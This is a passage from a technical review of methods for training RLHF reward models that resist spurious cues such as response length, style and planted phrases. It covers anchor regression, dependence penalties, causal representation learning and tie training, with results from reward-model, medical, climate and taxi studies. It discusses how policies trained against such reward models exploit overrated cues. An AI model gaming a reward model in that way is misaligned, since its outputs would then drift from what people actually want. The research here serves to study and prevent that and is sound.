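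They then described each response by 84 features, such as its length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added the datasets' records of users and the models that generated the responses. They used a small neural network to predict memorisation from these records and the differences between the two responses, then used Shapley values, a standard attribution method, to divide each prediction among the features. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

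These figures describe deliberately overtrained models. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one and then fell from 65% to 63% in PRISM and from 72% to 69% in Community Alignment. A developer who stops earlier would probably see less memorisation. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

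### Whether the memorised variables are usable anchors

In PRISM, the identity of the generating model was the strongest predictor of memorisation, contributing more than twice as much as the block of length and complexity features. The reward models did especially badly on unseen pairs when the annotator chose a response from a model that annotators usually disliked. The reward models' average scores also ranked the 21 generating models much as the annotators did, with a Kendall correlation above 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings.

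The reward models must therefore have picked up features of the text that differ between generators. This confirms the earlier doubt about using the generating model as an anchor, since the penalty may have little left to correct. If the penalty did have an effect, it would strengthen the link between reward and generator, a link that Verhoeven and colleagues consider an artefact of the dataset.

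It is also unclear whether that link is spurious. Some language models write better answers than others, so a reward model that recognises good answers will rank the generators correctly even if it ignores style. The same doubt applies to a test of style by Fein and colleagues. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under that model than under the other nine, then correlated this with the reward. The average size of the correlation was about 0.1, but all five reward models had a positive correlation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, between 0.18 and 0.37. They may all reward its style, or responses that resemble its writing may be better. Testing which explanation is right would require editing responses to change their style without changing their quality.

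In Community Alignment, a single language model wrote all the responses, so the generator can't explain differences in memorisation. The strength of the preference predicted memorisation best, followed by traits of the user. The most important trait was having at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues connect this to the collection wave, which they did not include as a feature. About 13% of users joined in the second wave. Nearly all of them had this level of education, and they made up most of the users who did. The researchers found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics.

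This result doesn't make the wave a usable anchor, because an anchor must also shift the cue. With one generating model and similar topics, the second wave may not have seen longer or shorter responses than the first. Noise could also explain the result, since if the second wave chose less consistently, a reward model would predict its choices poorly on unseen pairs and could fit them only by memorising, even if no variable had shifted. And because the data consist of choices, the wave label alone would have no effect in the penalty.

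The design also provides little evidence about an entirely new wave. Verhoeven and colleagues held out users rather than waves, so each copy still trained on roughly 80% of the second wave's users. Training on the first wave and testing on the second would better show what happens when a developer changes vendor.

### Length and compliance on unfamiliar pairs

In both datasets, response length and complexity mattered about twice as much for unseen pairs as for training pairs. In PRISM, the reward models did better on unseen pairs when the preferred response was the longer or more complex one, or when it complied with the request and the other did not, and they had to memorise the exceptions. The pairs with the most memorisation often had a very brief preferred response, sometimes a single word. This pattern appeared despite PRISM's 50-word limit.

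The direction was less clear in Community Alignment, where the models did somewhat better when the preferred response had more tokens, but somewhat worse when it had more sentences or more distinct words. Compliance had an effect in the same direction as in PRISM, but a much smaller one.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models overgeneralise simple cues and fall back on them when a pair is unfamiliar, but a model that gives length exactly the right weight would show the same pattern. In the example from the first section, judges choose the longer answer 73% of the time. On unseen pairs, a model with the correct length coefficient therefore gives the judge's choice a probability of 73% when the longer answer won and 27% when the shorter one did. If training on a pair raises either figure to 90%, memorisation is 17 points for pairs that fit the length cue and 63 points for the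 exceptions. The study shows that length helps to predict the models' behaviour on new pairs, at least in PRISM, but not that the models give it too much weight. Verhoeven and colleagues themselves say that their results are associations, not causal estimates.

The memorised exceptions are a practical problem for anchor regression. Pairs where the shorter response won are the best evidence that the length coefficient is too high, and a penalty computed on memorised pairs would not reflect that evidence.

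### Differences between datasets

Prompts, responses and judges change more between datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* compares three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The study mainly concerns reward models trained on labels from weaker models, but it also includes ordinary ones trained on each dataset's original labels. The accuracies below are for the ordinary models, which are based on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns both refer to the test data of the dataset in that row.

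| Test dataset | Mean length of preferred response (tokens) | Longer response preferred | Accuracy when trained on this dataset | Accuracy when trained on the other two in its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 56 | 59% | 72.6% | 61.0%, 64.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 389 | 56% | 79.3% | 67.8%, 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 275 | 56% | 77.3% | 71.5%, 73.5% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 38 | 43% | 72.5% | 64.9%, 70.2% |
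| PKU-SafeRLHF | 82 | 38% | 89.3% | 92.6%, 96.5% |
| RAIL | 47 | 34% | 91.1% | 90.2%, 81.2% |

Across these models and a second set based on Qwen3-8B, training on a different dataset from the same group lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. Based on the published accuracies, the average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

Differences in how often the longer response is preferred do not explain these losses. That rate is between 56% and 59% in all three helpfulness datasets, yet they have the larger losses. The length of their preferred responses differs up to sevenfold, which may matter more. The harmlessness results are harder to explain by any one difference. On RAIL's test data, a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scores about 10 points lower than one trained on RAIL. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test data, the model trained on RAIL again scores higher, by 7 points.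 The difference in average length between the two datasets is the same in both directions, so it alone can't explain why switching training data causes a loss in one and a gain in the other.

According to the study, prompts, response styles, response sources and judging rules all vary together, so one can't attribute the loss to any single factor. The type of judge also changes, since UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 rather than people.

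The same problem affects the share of pairs in which the longer response wins, which falls from 59% in Anthropic Helpful to 34% in RAIL. Judges of harmlessness may dislike length itself, which would be a different rule and so outside Theorem 1. Or they may prefer refusals of dangerous requests, which happen to be short. An average over the whole dataset can't distinguish these explanations.

If a developer combined the three helpfulness datasets and used the source as the anchor, anchor regression's guarantee would cover shifts in which prompts, responses and judges change together, as they do between these sources. The guarantee might help with a new dataset that differs from these in a similar way, but probably not with a policy that changes only the responses.

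A developer could partly check whether the new policy's responses differ from the training responses in the same ways that the training batches differ from each other. They would subtract the average features of the training responses from those of the policy's responses, then measure how much of the result a weighted sum of the differences between batches can reproduce. If a clear remainder is left, the policy has moved in a direction that no value of γ covers. Even without a remainder, the shift could fall outside the set that anchor regression covers, because the hidden causes and the ratings may not have moved as they did between batches. None of these three studies ran this check.

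## Tests of anchor regression on medical, transport and biological data

Researchers have tried anchor regression on bike rentals, gene activity, climate simulations, intensive-care patients and taxi fares. It often improved predictions under unfamiliar conditions, but the gains varied widely. It cut squared error by about 1% to 3% for most hospitals where it helped, and by far more in a climate simulation built to match the theory.

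Many of these figures are best cases. Researchers usually fit the model at many values of γ and plot the test error for each. Since γ = 1 is OLS, the lowest error on such a curve can't be higher than that of OLS, even if the penalty is useless. A developer has to choose γ before seeing the new data, so will usually gain less.

### Bike rentals and gene activity

Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, using 17,379 hours of data from 2011 and 2012. Rentals also vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the weather, so they used the date as the anchor and left it out of the features. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block in turn after training on the other four.

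They then compared the average squared error across test days. At the 90th percentile, the best γ was about 2 and gave an error 10% lower than that of OLS. As γ grew, the error fell on the hardest days and rose slightly on the easiest, as the theory predicts. The chi-squared rule from an earlier section gives γ = 2.7 for the 90th percentile, close to the best value, but 0.004 for the 5th percentile, where the best value was about 0.35.

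Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore advise choosing γ by cross-validation, with each day entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. For ratings, this would mean holding out whole batches. A random split would put every batch in both the training and test data, so the test would contain no new shift.

In their second trial, they tested whether associations between genes replicate across 13 human tissues, using data on 12,948 genes. For each of 200 randomly chosen genes, they ranked the other genes by how strongly each predicted its activity in one tissue, then counted how many of the top-ranked genes, up to 20, also ranked at the top in another tissue. The anchors included sex, the genotyping platform and statistical summaries of hidden variation. These summaries are not strictly exogenous, because they come partly from the gene data.

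One ranking used lasso coefficients after removing the anchors' effects, which corresponds to γ = 0. The other used each gene's smallest coefficient as γ varied from 0 to 1, which favours coefficients that stay large across that range. The second ranking replicated better, which supports using anchor stability as a check. This is not evidence that a larger penalty helps, because the second ranking used no γ above 1. Coefficients at γ = 8 and γ = 16 also replicated well, though Rothenhäusler and colleagues caution that their scientific meaning depends on the role of the anchor.

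Replication did not come with good predictions either. An ordinary lasso explained 37% of the variance in unseen samples from the same tissue, but in other tissues it did slightly worse than always predicting the average.

### A shift of known size

In the climate trial, the researchers knew exactly how far the test data had shifted. Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, predicted the heating effect of carbon dioxide from maps of surface temperature. They used the sun's strength as the anchor because it affects temperature but not the amount of carbon dioxide in these simulations. It varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in either direction in training and by up to 25 in the test. Both models had the same ridge penalty.

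| Model | Root-mean-square error, normal sun | Root-mean-square error, large solar changes |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| γ = 100 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The test shift was just over four times the training shift. The square-root rule requires a γ of about 17 to cover a shift that large, so γ = 100 was well above the minimum. The penalty made predictions worse when the sun was normal but more than halved the error when the sun changed a lot.

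This trial comes closest to measuring reliance on a spurious cue. Carbon dioxide followed the same path regardless of the sun's strength, so a model that predicted more of it under a stronger sun was attributing solar warming to carbon dioxide. With γ = 1, the model made this error consistently, and its residuals had a correlation of −0.95 with the sun's strength. With γ = 100, the correlation was −0.42. The sun's strength affected only the features, much as a random instruction to write at length would change a response but not the judge.

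However, Székely and colleagues made the training data by scaling down the solar pattern from the larger simulations, so the test shift had nearly the same direction as the training shift. By contrast, a policy that lengthens its answers may change them in different ways than an instruction to lengthen them does.

### Predicting outcomes in unfamiliar hospitals

The largest test is the intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues, which combines nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. They treated six databases as the core of the study and expected the other three to differ most: PICdb, from a Chinese children's hospital; Zigong, which covers only patients with suspected infections; and NWICU, from a group of Chicago-area hospitals that recorded data less densely.

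The researchers tested on each of the six core databases after training on the other five. To test on the three dissimilar databases, they trained on all six core ones. The anchor was the database each patient came from. Each model used 100 to 200 features, such as the average and trend of a patient's recent blood pressure, to predict one of four outcomes: blood lactate in 4 hours, blood creatinine in 24 hours, the onset of circulatory failure within 8 hours, or the onset of acute kidney injury within 48 hours.

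The study tested linear anchor regression and a version using boosted trees, which sum the predictions of many small decision trees. The table shows the clearest gains over γ = 1, at favourable values of γ. For kidney injury, the measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, a standard score for predicting rare events.

| Outcome | Model | Test database | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Linear | SICdb (Salzburg), Zigong, PICdb | Squared error 1–3% lower |
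| Creatinine | Boosted trees | eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III, NWICU | Squared error about 1% lower |
| Creatinine | Boosted trees | PICdb | Squared error about 3% lower |
| Kidney injury | Boosted trees | Several | Score about 1% higher |
| Kidney injury | Boosted trees | PICdb | Score about 4% higher |

For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped on some databases, often the three dissimilar ones. Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not uniformly positive.

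The error also varied much more between databases than between values of γ. Outcomes are harder to predict for some patients, so a hospital's error can be high even if its data haven't shifted. The original theory assumes that all environments are equally noisy, so the largest errors would indicate the largest shifts. Londschien and colleagues therefore needed a measure of dissimilarity other than the error to find out whether the penalty helped most where the shift was largest.

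### What the gains are worth in patients

They asked how many of a hospital's own patients a model must be trained on to perform as well as one trained only on outside data. For each database, they drew random groups of 25, 35, 50 and more local patients, trained a model on each group, and found the group size at which the typical local model performed as well as the outside one. If a small group is enough, the outside data have little value for that hospital, which suggests that it is very different from the places where those data were collected.

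For creatinine, the penalty roughly doubled this number on MIMIC-III with boosted trees, and on eICU, SICdb and Zigong with the linear model. The linear model's gain on eICU had looked small as a percentage of squared error, but such a gain can match the benefit of data from many more patients when extra local data improve predictions slowly.

The children's hospital, by contrast, had the largest percentage gains, but a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the outside model, even when the outside model used the best γ. Collecting a little local data would help such a hospital more than tuning γ.

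Londschien and colleagues also combined the two sources. For linear models, they refitted the coefficients on local patients while penalising their distance from the outside model's coefficients:

squared error on local patients + α × squared distance from the outside coefficients

Here α sets how much weight the outside model gets. With boosted trees, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for five of the six core databases. The outside data no longer helped once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available.

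A developer who changes vendor could refit a reward model's last layer in the same way on a small set of new ratings. This may help more than a better choice of γ, and can also correct for judges who follow a different rule, which the anchor penalty can't. To adapt to a new policy, the developer would need people to rate that policy's answers, and would probably need new ratings as the policy changed.

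### Choosing γ

To choose γ, Londschien and colleagues left out one core database at a time and chose the value with the lowest average error on the omitted databases. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4. They consider this range reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. This procedure only accounts for differences among the core databases, which are fairly similar to each other.

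Averaging also conflicts with the method's aim of protecting against the worst case. But choosing γ by the worst database would give too much weight to noisy databases, which is also a problem with GroupDRO.

Prior knowledge about the size of the shift isn't enough to choose γ either, because the best γ for the linear models also depended on the ordinary penalty. Londschien and colleagues know of no earlier work that explains this dependence, and they saw no clear pattern of this kind with boosted trees. Going from 500 to 2,000 trees hardly changed the shape of the curve, which suggests that the anchor penalty acts mainly through the first few hundred trees.

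In a second climate experiment, Székely and colleagues selected far larger values of γ. They predicted the heating effect of greenhouse gases in simulations from 27 climate models. The anchor was aerosols, fine particles that affect how much sunlight reaches the ground. They chose γ by giving equal weight to the total error and the part of the error that the anchor predicts. In 47 of 50 random splits of the climate models, this criterion selected γ = 1,000,000, the largest value they tried. The total error was about the same as with ridge regression, but the part predicted by the anchor was about half as large.

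The difference between 4 and a million probably comes partly from the selection rule. Ordinary prediction error favours a large γ only if the left-out data contain large shifts. A rule that also rewards independence from the anchor favours a large γ even without such shifts. The second rule would suit a reward model whose anchor is a random length instruction, but not one whose anchor also affects the ratings directly.

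### Anchors that break the assumptions

Londschien and colleagues also tested other anchors for predicting lactate: the database combined with admission type, insurance, ward and year; the patient's identity; and diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes can depend on how the patient fared and are not exogenous.

With every anchor, some γ above 1 lowered the linear model's error on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. The results for boosted trees were similar but noisier. Londschien and colleagues conclude that anchor regression tolerates some violations of exogeneity. This makes imperfect anchors such as prompt source more attractive for a reward model meant to predict ratings from a new vendor, but it provides little evidence about reliance on length.

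The result for patient identity is relevant to annotator identity because both are anchors with thousands of levels and often only a few dozen observations per level. This limits the effective γ, but the penalty could still help.

In *Anchor Data Augmentation*, Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023) group similar data points into clusters and use the clusters as anchors, so they don't need a recorded anchor. For each minibatch, they pick γ at random, apply a rescaled version of the anchor-regression transformation, and train a neural network on the result. This creates extra training data but doesn't add the anchor penalty.

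They tested it on groups missing from the training data. On a computer-game dataset split by players' skill level, the average error fell from 6.15 to 5.30, or about 14%. On crime data split by state, the error fell from 0.136 to 0.130. On altered images of clothing, the error rose from 0.164 to 0.175, although they conclude that they found no case in which the method did harm.

Extra training data may be a better explanation for the gains than protection against shifts. Schneider and colleagues also cut the error by about 14% on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, where the training and test data came from the same source.

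### Taxi fares before and during the pandemic

Londschien tested neural networks more directly, using CVaR anchor regression on New York taxi trips. This version focuses the penalty on the worst-fitting environments. The models predicted the logarithm of the total fare from the trip's distance, duration, time of day, payment type and a few other features. The training data were 6.03 million trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as the anchor. The test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people used taxis.

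Londschien fitted a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units. In all three, focusing the penalty on fewer zones while lowering γ reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones and kept the overall average error similar. The gain extended to roughly the worst fifth of zones.

The neural network shows that minibatch training with the penalty is feasible. Each minibatch contained 8,352 trips, 32 from every zone, and Londschien corrected for the noise in the zone averages. A minibatch that large would take a lot of compute with a language model, but a developer with five vendors would need only 160 responses to include 32 from each vendor.

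In the taxi test, the anchor was the zone, but the main change was over time. A developer might similarly use vendors as the anchor and then face a new policy. The taxi results suggest that some protection can carry over to a different kind of change. However, the test mainly compared two forms of anchor regression, and Londschien matched the two forms' settings by average error on the April data, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

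### The record of similar methods

Anchor regression is one of many methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several sources to predict well on an unseen one. The usual baseline is ordinary training on all the sources pooled together, and it has proved hard to beat, as *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) documents. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that this baseline, when carefully tuned, outperformed the leading methods on average. In 2025, an improved version called ERM++ outperformed the newer methods too. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says the 2021 result led the field to focus on careful evaluation.

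The standard benchmarks consist mostly of images, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (September 2026) used spoken language, which is closer to a reward model's input. It trained models to recognise which language a speaker was using under different recording conditions. Models trained on several conditions did better than the average model trained on one. Adding an explicit penalty for differences between conditions did not consistently improve results further.

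Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain that result. Even when the researchers used data from the target condition to select a model, accuracy improved only slightly. In the hospital study, by contrast, the γ chosen without target data was too small for the most dissimilar databases.

Londschien and colleagues describe their result as a rare success and cite earlier work in which other domain-generalisation methods barely improved on simple baselines for intensive-care data. The results may differ because anchor regression can fall back on ordinary training by setting γ = 1. The hospital gains are also small enough that averaging over many tasks in a benchmark could easily hide them.

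The type of shift may matter more for reward models. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* studies cases where the same input should get different labels in different domains, which it describes as common in language data. This corresponds to judges who follow different rules, and no value of γ protects against it. The paper instead suggests telling the model which domain it is predicting for. A reward model could take the intended group of users as an input if the developer knows the group at deployment.

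### From new hospitals to new policies

A new hospital is a reasonable analogue of a new annotation vendor, because equipment, treatments and patients all change together, just as prompts, responses and judges do. If the comparison holds, anchor regression might slightly improve predictions of the new vendor's ratings, and perhaps improve them more if the vendor is unusual.

Training adapts a new policy to the reward model's errors. These tests include no similar adaptation, because hospital patients and taxi passengers don't change their behaviour to obtain a high prediction. The test errors are also averages over ordinary cases, while training may push a policy towards the few kinds of response that the reward model overrates most.

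A reward model can have lower error on new data without relying less on length, as the generous-vendor example showed. A developer who repeated the hospital study with vendors in place of hospitals would therefore also need to measure, at each γ, how much the reward changes when an edit makes a response longer without changing its content.

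## Experiments that train reward models to ignore spurious cues

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model with the anchor penalty. The closest evidence comes from other methods with the same aim. Some penalise dependence between the reward and a known cue, some split the model's internal features into useful and spurious parts, and others change the training data. Most reduce reliance on the cue they target, but usually in tests where the researchers planted the cue.

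### Penalising dependence on a known cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty that pushes the distribution of rewards to be the same whatever the value of the cue. They sort responses into bins by the cue, such as ranges of length, and minimise

Bradley–Terry loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs a cue value for every response but no record of batches or annotators. A conditional version compares the bins separately for chosen and rejected responses.

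In one test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained a policy against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the conditional version lowered it to 19.8%.

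In another test, the policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table averages the published results over three concepts per dataset. Bias measures how much mentioning the concept sways the classification, regardless of direction.

| Reviews | Reward model | Accuracy when the concept is present | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
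| Yelp | Standard | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Penalty | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional penalty | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Standard | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Penalty | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional penalty | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Standard | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon shoes | Penalty | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon shoes | Conditional penalty | 82.4% | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias the most on all three datasets, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 28 points on Yelp to a loss of 16 on IMDB, so a developer couldn't have predicted the change in accuracy from the reduction in bias.

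Making rewards independent of a cue is also different from making the model ignore it. In an invented example, completeness has variance 1, length equals completeness plus independent noise of variance 1, and the true reward equals completeness. A model that scores only completeness ignores length, but its rewards still correlate with length because complete answers tend to be longer. The penalty is therefore above zero. To remove the correlation, the model must subtract 0.5 for every unit of length. A policy that adds one unit of real content then gains 0.5 instead of 1, because the content also adds one unit of length.

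Wang and colleagues assume that the part of a response unaffected by the cue is independent of it, which isn't true in this example. They acknowledge that independence is necessary for an invariant reward but doesn't guarantee one. In their length test, a larger λ made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. They interpret this as less bias, but an excessive penalty would produce the same pattern. Anchor regression with a random length instruction wouldn't change the correct model in this example, because the instruction can't predict the model's residuals.

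### Several cues at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise several cues together. Their method shares the name PRISM with the dataset discussed earlier but has no connection to it. It minimises

average of −log σ(reward difference − λ₁K) + λ₂ × sum over cues of (correlation between reward and cue)²

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and K measures how similar the cues of the two responses are, from 0 to 1. When the cues are similar, the model needs a larger reward difference to reach the same loss, so training puts more weight on pairs where the cues can't explain the choice. But this effect is small, because Ye and colleagues keep λ₁ at or below 0.1, which increases the influence of a matched pair by at most about 10%. The correlation penalty may therefore account for most of the method's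 effect.

They compute length and vocabulary variety directly and have GPT-4o score other attributes, including sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is an odd choice, because a good reward should correlate with it.

The method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, while an ordinary reward model of the same size, from the project that supplied the training data, scored 84.7. The results on RM-Bench are more informative about cues because that benchmark pairs correct and incorrect answers written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting). The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split and the incorrect answer has it in the Hard split, so a model that ignored style would score about the same on both.

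Ye and colleagues' model had the best overall accuracy of 13 models, at 71.0%, but it scored 90.6% on Easy and only 46.9% on Hard, where five other models did better. Yet its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on the same benchmark. One possible reason is that the penalty measures correlation across a batch of many prompts, which Fein and colleagues found can differ greatly from the correlation within a prompt.

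The method's theoretical guarantee bounds the error from limited samples and from approximating the kernel (the function that measures similarity), but not the error after the data distribution shifts. An earlier method, group-invariant policy training (2023), addressed differences between groups of data when training the policy instead of the reward model.

### Separating useful factors from spurious ones

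Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove the cue before training the reward model. They assume that hidden factors generate the text, and that the cue is related to some of these factors and independent of the rest. An autoencoder learns both groups of factors by minimising

reconstruction error + β × distance from an assumed distribution + λ × dependence between the useful factors and the cue

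The reward model then sees only the useful factors. Ng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this approach can recover all the information in those factors and nothing else. The proof requires the text to determine the factors exactly, and the cue to affect the probability of every event that involves the spurious factors, though two different cue values can be enough.

This guarantee concerns recovering the right features, whereas anchor regression's guarantee concerns prediction error. The method also classifies anything that depends on the cue as spurious. If the cue is length and complete answers are longer, completeness is classified as spurious too, and the reward model can no longer use it.

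The experiments tested the method by varying how often a planted cue accompanied the correct answer. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

| Reward model | Planted agreement phrase | Planted concept in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Useful factors only | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Separating the factors clearly improved the worst-case result, but it was still only 11 to 14 points above random scoring. The experiments also used networks that are small by current standards, a BERT encoder and a GPT-2 decoder.

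A further comparison suggests that separation explains only part of the gain. On shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the autoencoder's factors, including the spurious ones, reached 55%. Removing the spurious factors added only five points but reduced the average bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result that needs no cue labels. Suppose each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden factors. If every annotator cares about all the useful factors, and no spurious factor influences all of them, then the factors that influence every annotator are the useful ones, and sufficiently varied data identify them. Differences between annotators' rules help here, whereas the anchor penalty can't correct for them. But if every annotator likes long answers, length counts as useful. Ng and colleagues didn't test this version.

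*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that separates the factors without cue labels. It splits the network's features into two parts and computes the reward from the first. One term in the loss limits how much information the first part can hold, and another requires both parts together to reconstruct the original features. An additional network is trained to predict preferences from the second part, while the features are adjusted to make its predictions fail.

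It isn't clear why this would remove a spurious cue. Length predicts preferences in the training data, so making the second part useless for prediction moves length into the first part, where the reward can use it. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and it tends to discard whatever predicts preferences least, which isn't necessarily what is spurious.

CausalRM nevertheless outperformed a standard reward model. On unseen pairs from the training distribution, its accuracy was 70.1% for maths and 72.3% for dialogue, against 67.9% and 70.6% for the standard model. On other datasets, its accuracy was 2.6 points higher for both tasks. Its average reward also varied little with response length. The standard model gave longer maths solutions lower rewards, so this is another case where correcting for a supposed preference for length would make things worse.

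The researchers planted an opening phrase in 80% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected training responses, then added it to chosen and rejected test responses at the same rate. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on the original dataset fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM, and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split the features, so limiting information may account for about three quarters of CausalRM's improvement over the standard model.

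However, reward accuracy poorly predicted how well a policy would perform. InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate on maths than the standard model, but the policy trained against it solved 48.0% of the original maths problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained against the standard model and 74.0% for the one trained against CausalRM.

### When users have different objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran the experiment closest to a change of annotators. In their set-up, a user's objective affects both the prompt and the preferred response, and they vary the strength of this confounding. They conclude that ordinary reward models can fail here and that methods based on causal inference can make them more robust.

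The strength of the confounding affects how much a reward model rewards length. Suppose some users want detail and add one point per unit of length, while others want brevity and subtract one. A share s of technical prompts comes from users who want detail. If the reward model is given the prompt but not the user's objective, its best length coefficient for technical prompts is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. This is 0 at s = 0.5 and 0.8 at s = 0.9.

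The stronger confounding makes predictions better for typical users and worse for everyone else. When someone who wants brevity writes a technical prompt, the model with s = 0.9 adds 0.8 per unit of length, but that user would subtract 1.

Using the objective as an anchor wouldn't help, because the penalty can't correct for judges who follow different rules. Giving the reward model the objective as an input would work better, but the model would need enough unusual cases to learn a coefficient for each group. At s = 0.99, only about 10 of every 1,000 technical prompts would come from users who want brevity.

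### Why more data may not remove a cue

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that standard preference training can leave weight on spurious cues even with unlimited data. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With linear features, the DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result also applies to a linear reward model.

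Let δ be the winning response's features minus the losing response's. If reward differences are small, training on unlimited data ends with weights w that satisfy

average of (δδᵀ) × w = 2 × average of δ

Spurious features can gain weight if they differ on average between winners and losers, or if they correlate with features that matter. Moya and colleagues prove that in either case the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning that they vanish only if the terms in the solution happen to cancel.

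That exception is important, as the following new, unpublished calculation shows. Suppose the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with weights v, and the model measures every feature they use. For small reward differences, the average of δ is then half the average of δδᵀ times v. Substituting this into the equation gives w = v. If the judges put no weight on length, the model's weight on length is therefore also zero, however strongly length correlates with quality.

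For example, let the differences in completeness and length both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The judges give completeness a weight of 0.5 and ignore length. Winning answers are still longer by 0.15 on average, but training recovers the weights 0.5 and 0. If the model's measure of completeness contains noise of variance 1, however, training gives completeness a weight of 0.20 and length a weight of 0.18, and more data does not correct this. The theorem therefore matters most when the model measures quality imperfectly or omits a hidden cause such as expertise, which is probably the usual case.

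### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses with different spurious features. The developer labels the winner at random or includes each pair twice, once with each response as the winner. If the reward model scores the two responses m apart, the average loss over both labels is

½ log(1 + eᵐ) + ½ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) ≈ log 2 + m²/8

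This loss is smallest when m is zero. The features that matter are equal in both responses, so training can reduce the loss only by shrinking the reward difference caused by the spurious features. Moya and colleagues prove that adding ties reduces the spurious weights in their linear setting, under an additional stability assumption.

The m² term is closely related to the anchor penalty. In the first length example, suppose there is one tie for every four ratings and each tie has a length difference of 4 units. The squared-error version then adds 0.25 × (4b)² = 4b² to the OLS loss, which is the same as raising γ from 1 to 5. The length coefficient therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.29, and the worst-case guarantee for shifts in length is the same as for anchor regression with γ = 5.

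Using a tie means assuming that the extra length has no value, as in the correction by Fein and colleagues, rather than estimating its value from ratings. Ties can vary any number of cues separately, which a few dozen batches cannot do, but only if someone can tell when two responses are equally good.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network, with the spurious correlation reversed at deployment. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

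They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer, but irrelevant details such as the street number had a correlation of 0.99 with hotel quality in the training data.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small differences in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
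| With 30% ties, large differences in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties improved accuracy under both changes with almost no loss on familiar data. Even ties with small differences produced more than half of the gain under reversal, so a developer might benefit without knowing which details to vary.

Tie training relies on accurate judgments that two responses are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter raised the case where the best available judgment is an imperfect proxy for quality. The respondent agreed that tie training can't improve on that judgment, though it can remove cues that only affect hastier judgments. Suppose careful annotators value completeness at one point per unit and length at 0.2. They will call two answers equal when one has an extra unit of completeness and the other is five units longer.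 Training on those ties preserves the 0.2 weight on length.

### Choosing which ties to use

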